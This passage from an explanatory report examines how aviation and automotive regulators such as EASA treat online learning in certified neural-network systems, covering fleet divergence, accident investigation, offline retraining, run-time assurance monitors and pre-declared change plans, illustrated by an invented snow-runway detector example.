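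Divergence also makes faults harder to correct. When engineers find a fault in a frozen model, they know that every aircraft has it and can replace the model throughout the fleet. With online learning, the fault might be in only some aircraft, so they would have to check each one. The F-15 flights suggest that such differences can appear within hours.

One objection is that aviation already relies on pilots, who also learn and differ from one another. Authorities license them individually and require regular checks, but do not expect any two to respond identically. The comparison is useful but limited, because examiners have long experience of how human skills develop and fail, and a pilot who handles a crosswind well in one simulator session will probably do so in a slightly different one. A neural network can fail when its input changes by too little for a person to notice.

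The comparison still suggests a reasonable restriction, which is to check each aircraft's model periodically and restore the approved weights if it fails. A manufacturer could also combine the data from all aircraft and send each the same new weights. The models would then no longer diverge, but if engineers tested and released each version, this would be retraining rather than online learning.

### Accident investigation

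EASA lists supporting accident and incident investigations among the reasons AI systems need to be explainable. Investigators would need to know which weights an aircraft was using at the time, and preferably why it had learned them.

Recording the weights is easy if they change once a day. A network with 10 million weights, each stored in 4 bytes, takes up 40 megabytes, so a year of daily copies would need about 15 gigabytes per aircraft. The aircraft could send each copy to the ground before its next flight. To explain a change, investigators would also need the images and labels that produced it, which take more space but are still manageable.

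Accident investigation is the weakest reason for excluding online learning, because a recording requirement would largely address it. If a controller changes many times a second, the aircraft could record the inputs, and investigators could rerun the learning algorithm on them. This requires the algorithm to always give the same result from the same inputs and the recorder to capture everything that affected it.

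### The harm of keeping a model frozen

A frozen model can also cause harm if its surroundings change, so excluding online learning is not necessarily the cautious choice that the coverage premise assumes. Regulators could take this harm into account. EASA acknowledges that some AI applications bring a demonstrable safety benefit that conventional methods could not provide, and its latest draft concept paper, according to mefby, would give applicants some credit for such a benefit.

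The fair comparison is with a model that engineers retrain from time to time. NASA's Agogino and colleagues describe this as the typical arrangement. Suppose drift adds a to the model's failure rate each year, and T is the time between releases in years. If each release removes the accumulated drift, the average added failure rate is

aT/2

If a is one failure in 10,000 landings and engineers release a new version every three months, drift adds one failure in 80,000 landings on average. An online learner might remove this entirely. But suppose it also adopted a bad update once every 1,000 days, failed on 1% of landings as a result, and took ten days to recover. This would add

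(10/1,000) × 1% = 0.01%

or one failure in 10,000 landings, eight times the harm of the drift.

Other assumptions reverse the result. If drift were ten times as fast and re-approval took a year, the frozen model would have one extra failure in 2,000 landings, five times the online learner's rate. All these figures are invented, and the real ones would differ for each function. They show that the case for online learning depends more on whether the world changes faster than engineers can retrain and re-approve the model than on how much it changes.

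For most of the systems that the guidance covers today, retraining is probably fast enough, so drift alone is a weak objection to postponing online learning, though a much stronger one to banning it permanently. When an aircraft's tail has just been damaged, there is no time to retrain the system and install a new version. NASA's F-15 flights addressed this kind of emergency, with mixed results. Learning within seconds might save the aircraft, and a permanent ban would rule out such learning even if engineers later found a way to show that it was safe.

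## How approved systems may still change using service data

Makers can still improve a model that was frozen at approval by recording data in service, looking for drift and new hazards, retraining the model offline, verifying the result, obtaining approval and installing the new version. The guidance for both aircraft and cars allows this, but it can be slow. In the invented example below, a fleet flies for 11 months with a detector that its maker knows is weak in snow. Two proposals, run-time assurance and pre-declared change plans, would allow some changes without a new approval each time. Run-time assurance works best for controllers, because a simple monitor can often catch their mistakes, while a pre-declared change plan works best for updates that engineers can foresee and test. Neither is enough for a perception network that keeps learning in service.

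### EASA's statement on the proposed rules

EASA says that under NPA 2025-07, models may be updated only through offline retraining. In Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, a trade article on the proposal, the agency says that online learning during operations is at this stage "not permitted in certified environments". It expects updates to be controlled and documented, with continuous monitoring in service.

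EASA's statement to Halldale goes further than Issue 02 and the drone-industry blog's account of the proposal, which only place online learning out of scope. The article is undated, but in it EASA discusses a proposal it published in November 2025. The statement has no legal force, and the adopted text will decide whether a manufacturer can still seek a special condition. But it shows that the limit is deliberate. EASA said it wanted innovation to develop within "clearly defined and manageable safety boundaries".

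### What each document asks for

EUROCAE's scope note for AIR6988/ER-022 only outlines this route and doesn't specify who looks for problems or what counts as one. EASA's Issue 02 covers both points in numbered objectives, and the table of contents of ISO/PAS 8800 (*Road vehicles*, 2024) lists a whole clause on measures during operation.

| Step | EASA Issue 02 | AIR6988/ER-022 scope note | ISO/PAS 8800 |
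|---|---|---|---|
| Record data | SA-02, EXP-08, EXP-09 | System may collect data | 14.7 |
| Detect drift or new hazards | SA-03, EXP-05 to EXP-07, ORG-03 | Not mentioned | 14.5, 14.8.1 |
| Reduce the risk meanwhile | ORG-03, existing airworthiness rules | Not mentioned | 14.6, 14.8.2 |
| Retrain offline | CM-01, DM and LM objectives | Separate learning environment | 11.4.9, 14.8.3 |
| Verify | LM-09, LM-16, IMP-06 to IMP-12 | Not mentioned | 12, 14.8.3 |
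| Obtain approval | Section C.6.3 | Not mentioned | 14.8.3 |
| Install | CM-01 | New version of the system | 14.8.3 |

Under EASA's guidance, airlines use recorded data to check that their crews are using the system safely, manufacturers use it to check that the system still performs as designed, and investigators use it to reconstruct accidents. Only the investigators need a crash-protected recorder. For the other two purposes, the data must show when the system deviated from its expected behaviour, how badly, and what inputs and outputs led up to it. Manufacturers must also be able to follow trends over long periods.

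Pilots may object to some of this. The European Cockpit Association, which represents them, told Halldale that manufacturers should use pilot-generated data only with the pilots' collective consent and within the scope of the originally certified system. Read strictly, that condition could prevent a manufacturer from using the recordings to train a new version.

Detection depends on monitors in the aircraft and on analysis on the ground. Under EXP-05 to EXP-07, the system checks that its inputs, its outputs and its confidence in those outputs stay within specified limits. The input checks cover distribution as well as range, because a month in which half the pictures show a snow-covered runway is abnormal even though any one of those pictures may be normal. EASA notes that such checks are fairly simple for a few sensor readings but much harder for images, where the system may need a separate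 program to recognise unfamiliar pictures.

Under SA-03, the manufacturer decides before approval which measurements it will follow, how often it will evaluate them and what result will trigger action. ORG-03 requires a standing process for finding and resolving problems. If the data reveal a possible unsafe condition in an aircraft, existing rules require the manufacturer to investigate and report it. EASA can then issue an airworthiness directive, which obliges operators to act by a set date. Air traffic service providers must already specify their monitoring criteria in the safety assessment for any change to their systems.

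The headings of Clause 14 in the PAS follow much the same order, with field data, risk evaluation and countermeasures before retraining. ISO also lists guidance on safe operation and preventing misuse, which matter more for cars because their drivers have no special training.

### How much of the approval to repeat

Issue 02 is vague about which objectives a retrained model must meet again. EASA lists the objectives that apply again after four kinds of change: a new place of use (such as another airport), a new function, new development tools, or a new onboard computer. The list does not include retraining a model for the same task with more data. A preliminary note calls modifications to earlier models "not warranted", although the same part of the paper says applicants may consider them.

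Using the system in a new place is probably the closest case. The manufacturer has to collect, label and check new data, and repeat most of the training work and almost all of the installation work. It can reuse its earlier evidence on the model's architecture and choice of learning algorithm.

The time needed to approve a change may depend largely on how it is classified. European rules divide changes to an aircraft's design into minor and major ones. An approved design organisation can approve minor changes itself, but major ones normally go to EASA. EASA wrote that AI may require new classification criteria but did not propose any, so it is unclear whether a detector with the same function and new weights would count as a minor change.

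In countries that apply UN Regulation 156, carmakers must have a system for managing software updates and must assess whether each update affects the vehicle's type approval.

### An invented example: a detector that misses runways in snow

Suppose a detector outlines the runway on the pilot's display. Its approval allows a miss rate of 2%, meaning it can fail to find the runway in time on 2 approaches in 100. A fleet of 200 aircraft makes 200,000 approaches a year. Of these, 4,000 are to snow-covered runways, spread evenly from December to March. All figures in this example are invented.

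The approval test included only 50 approaches in snow. The detector missed one, which is exactly 2%, but its true miss rate in snow is 6%. The chance that such a detector misses no more than one runway in 50 is

0.94⁵⁰ + 50 × 0.06 × 0.94⁴⁹ ≈ 19%

so the result was lucky but not remarkable.

The manufacturer counts a miss when an aircraft lands without the detector having outlined the runway, so nobody has to label images at this stage. It has set a threshold of 18 misses in 500 approaches for each weather condition. A detector with a 2% miss rate would reach that threshold about 1% of the time, and one with a 6% miss rate would reach it more than 99% of the time. By 15 December, the fleet has made 500 approaches in snow with 30 misses.

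A threshold for all approaches together would probably not have revealed the problem. Over a full year, the overall miss rate would be

(196,000 × 2% + 4,000 × 6%) / 200,000 = 2.08%

which is barely above the approved rate.

On 22 December, the manufacturer introduces an interim operating limit that requires pilots to switch off the display whenever the airport reports snow on the runway. In the week before the limit takes effect, the fleet makes about another 230 snow approaches, with roughly nine more misses than expected at the approved rate. Pilots fly the winter's remaining 3,270 snow approaches without the aid.

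The detector keeps running and recording while its display is off. By the end of February, the manufacturer has data from 3,000 approaches in snow. People mark the runways in the images, and engineers put 2,000 approaches into the training set, 400 into the validation set and 600 into the test set. They keep all the approaches to an airport in the same set, so that the test does not include runways used in training or validation.

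The first retrained model misses only 1% of runways in snow. But the validation data also show that its miss rate in all other conditions has risen from 2% to 3%. Over a year, it would have this effect:

- in snow, 4,000 × 5% = 200 fewer misses
- elsewhere, 196,000 × 1% = 1,960 more misses

The engineers reject this model, add more of the original images to the training set and train again. An online learner might have adapted to snow within weeks, but it could have made the same bad tradeoff without anyone noticing.

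The second model misses 6 of the 600 runways in the snow test, and its miss rate elsewhere stays at 2%. A detector with a true miss rate of 2% in snow would have less than a 5% chance of missing six or fewer, so the engineers can be 95% confident that the new rate is below the limit. Seven misses would have been too many for that level of confidence.

The snow result alone is not enough for approval. Under EASA's objectives, the engineers also have to:

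- measure performance across all pairs of operating conditions, such as snow at night (LM-16)
- show that converting the model for the aircraft's computer has not damaged it (IMP-06 and IMP-08)
- test it with noisy inputs and in adverse weather, for which EASA gives snow and fog as examples (IMP-09 and IMP-10)
- test it on the aircraft's computer and with its cameras (IMP-11)
- update the safety assessment with the new failure rates (SA-01)

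The old model remains in the aircraft throughout.

| Period | Work | Use of the old model |
|---|---|---|
| 15 to 22 December | Investigation | All approaches |
| 22 December to end of February | Data collection | Not in snow |
| March and April | Labelling | Not in snow |
| May and June | Retraining | Not in snow |
| July and August | Verification | Not in snow |
| September and October | Approval | Not in snow |
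| 1 to 15 November | Installation | Not in snow, until replaced |

The fleet therefore uses the old model for 11 months after the problem is discovered. A further delay of just over two weeks would extend into the next winter. Most of the danger ends after a week, however, when the operating limit takes effect. The limit is workable because pilots can land without the display. A driverless car needs its pedestrian detector, so a carmaker with the same problem might have to suspend the service whenever it snowed.

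### Run-time assurance

ASTM International, an American standards body, describes a different approach in its standard practice F3269. It published the first version for drones in 2017 and extended it to other aircraft in 2021. A conventional monitor watches a complex function, such as a neural network, and checks whether the aircraft is about to leave limits that engineers set in advance. If so, a switch transfers control to a simpler recovery function. Engineers verify the monitor, the switch and the recovery function by established methods, so they do not have to prove that the complex function is always right.

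The F-16 fighter has a system that works on this principle, with the pilot as the complex function that nobody has to verify. The system predicts the aircraft's path, compares it with a terrain map, and takes over to pull up if a crash is imminent.

The same idea could contain a controller that keeps learning to steer an aircraft along the runway centreline. Let y be the aircraft's distance from the centreline and v the speed at which it is moving away. The backup controller needs a time t to take over and can then slow the sideways movement at a rate a. If w is the greatest safe distance from the centreline, the monitor must switch while

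|y| + vt + v²/(2a) ≤ w

With v = 2 metres per second, t = 0.5 seconds and a = 0.5 metres per second squared, the aircraft moves another 5 metres before the backup stops it. If w is 15 metres, the monitor must switch no later than 10 metres from the centreline. This condition does not depend on the learned weights, so it stays valid however much they change.

This is a strong answer to the argument that nobody can test every version of a changing model, because the evidence describes the monitor and the backup, which stay the same. But the monitor also relies on assumptions. On an icy runway, *a* might fall to 0.2, and the aircraft would then move another 11 metres, so a monitor that still waited until 10 metres would act too late.

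Even with a backup, a controller that learns badly makes the aircraft less safe, because a backup that is needed more often also fails more often. Engineers could count how many times the backup takes over and switch off learning when the count gets too high.

Run-time assurance leaves two other problems. A controller can behave badly without crossing a limit, as NASA's F-15 did when learning made it prone to oscillation. The more serious problem is that perception is hard to monitor. A monitor can measure how far an aircraft is from the centreline, but no simple program can check an image to decide whether the detector was right to report no runway, and a program that could would be a better detector than the network.

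A monitor could partly check the network by comparing the outline with the runway's known dimensions, or with its position according to satellite navigation. However, if the monitor allowed differences of up to 30 metres, a network that had gradually learned a 10-metre error would always pass. Pedestrian detection is harder to check because no map shows where pedestrians are. Radar can confirm that something is in the road, but if it also misses a pedestrian, the monitor has no data showing that the network is wrong.

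EASA already recommends a similar arrangement for frozen models. Under SRM-01 and SRM-02, an applicant that cannot fully meet the learning assurance or explainability objectives may reduce the remaining risk by monitoring the model's output and falling back on a traditional system. Online learning remains outside the guidance even with these measures, which also cannot make up for gaps in the safety or security assessment. According to mefby, proposed Issue 03 would add an independent "operational oversight system" for highly automated aircraft, but its stated purpose is to take the place of a human monitor.

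### Pre-declared change plans

With a pre-declared change plan, like those the US Food and Drug Administration accepts for medical devices, the authority approves certain future changes together with the original system. The developer describes the planned changes, explains how it will develop and test them, and assesses their risks. The developer can then make those changes without a new application. The EU's AI Act has a comparable exception, but it does not apply to aircraft.

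For the runway detector, a plan might contain the following:

- **Kind of change:** retraining on new images of conditions the approval already covers, with the same architecture, cameras and function.
- **Limits:** the miss rate may not rise by more than half a percentage point in any condition.
- **Tests:** at most 6 misses in 600 new approaches in the condition concerned, followed by all the original tests.

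This plan would have rejected the first retrained model, because its miss rate outside snow rose by a full percentage point. It would have allowed the second without a separate approval, saving two of the 11 months. The other nine months went on collecting and labelling data, training, testing and installation, which would still have been needed. A manufacturer that released several updates a year would save more time.

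Approval of a change plan covers a range of configurations, which addresses the objection that an authority can approve only one. EASA's Issue 02 does not provide for such plans, but EASA could add them when it writes criteria for classifying design changes. It also expects to reconsider which AI-related changes a design organisation may approve itself, and a change plan could form part of that permission.

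However, the plan does not supply the evidence for each change. Each one still needs fresh, correctly labelled test data, and the test loses its value if its results keep influencing later versions. A plan also covers only the changes foreseen when it was written. Retraining for snow would fit because snow was already an approved condition, but retraining for a new kind of runway lighting might not, even if the engineers could adapt the model in the same way.

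These gaps are manageable when engineers carry out the plan, but an online learner would have to carry it out itself, in the aircraft or car. A controller could combine a plan with run-time assurance: the plan would limit what it learned, and the monitor would catch dangerous mistakes. It is unconfirmed whether anyone tested an online learner under either arrangement in an aircraft or road vehicle in 2025 or 2026. Even with both, a perception network would lack a reliable source of correct answers. People could supply them by labelling the images before each update, but the manufacturer would then be retraining the model offline, with faster approval.
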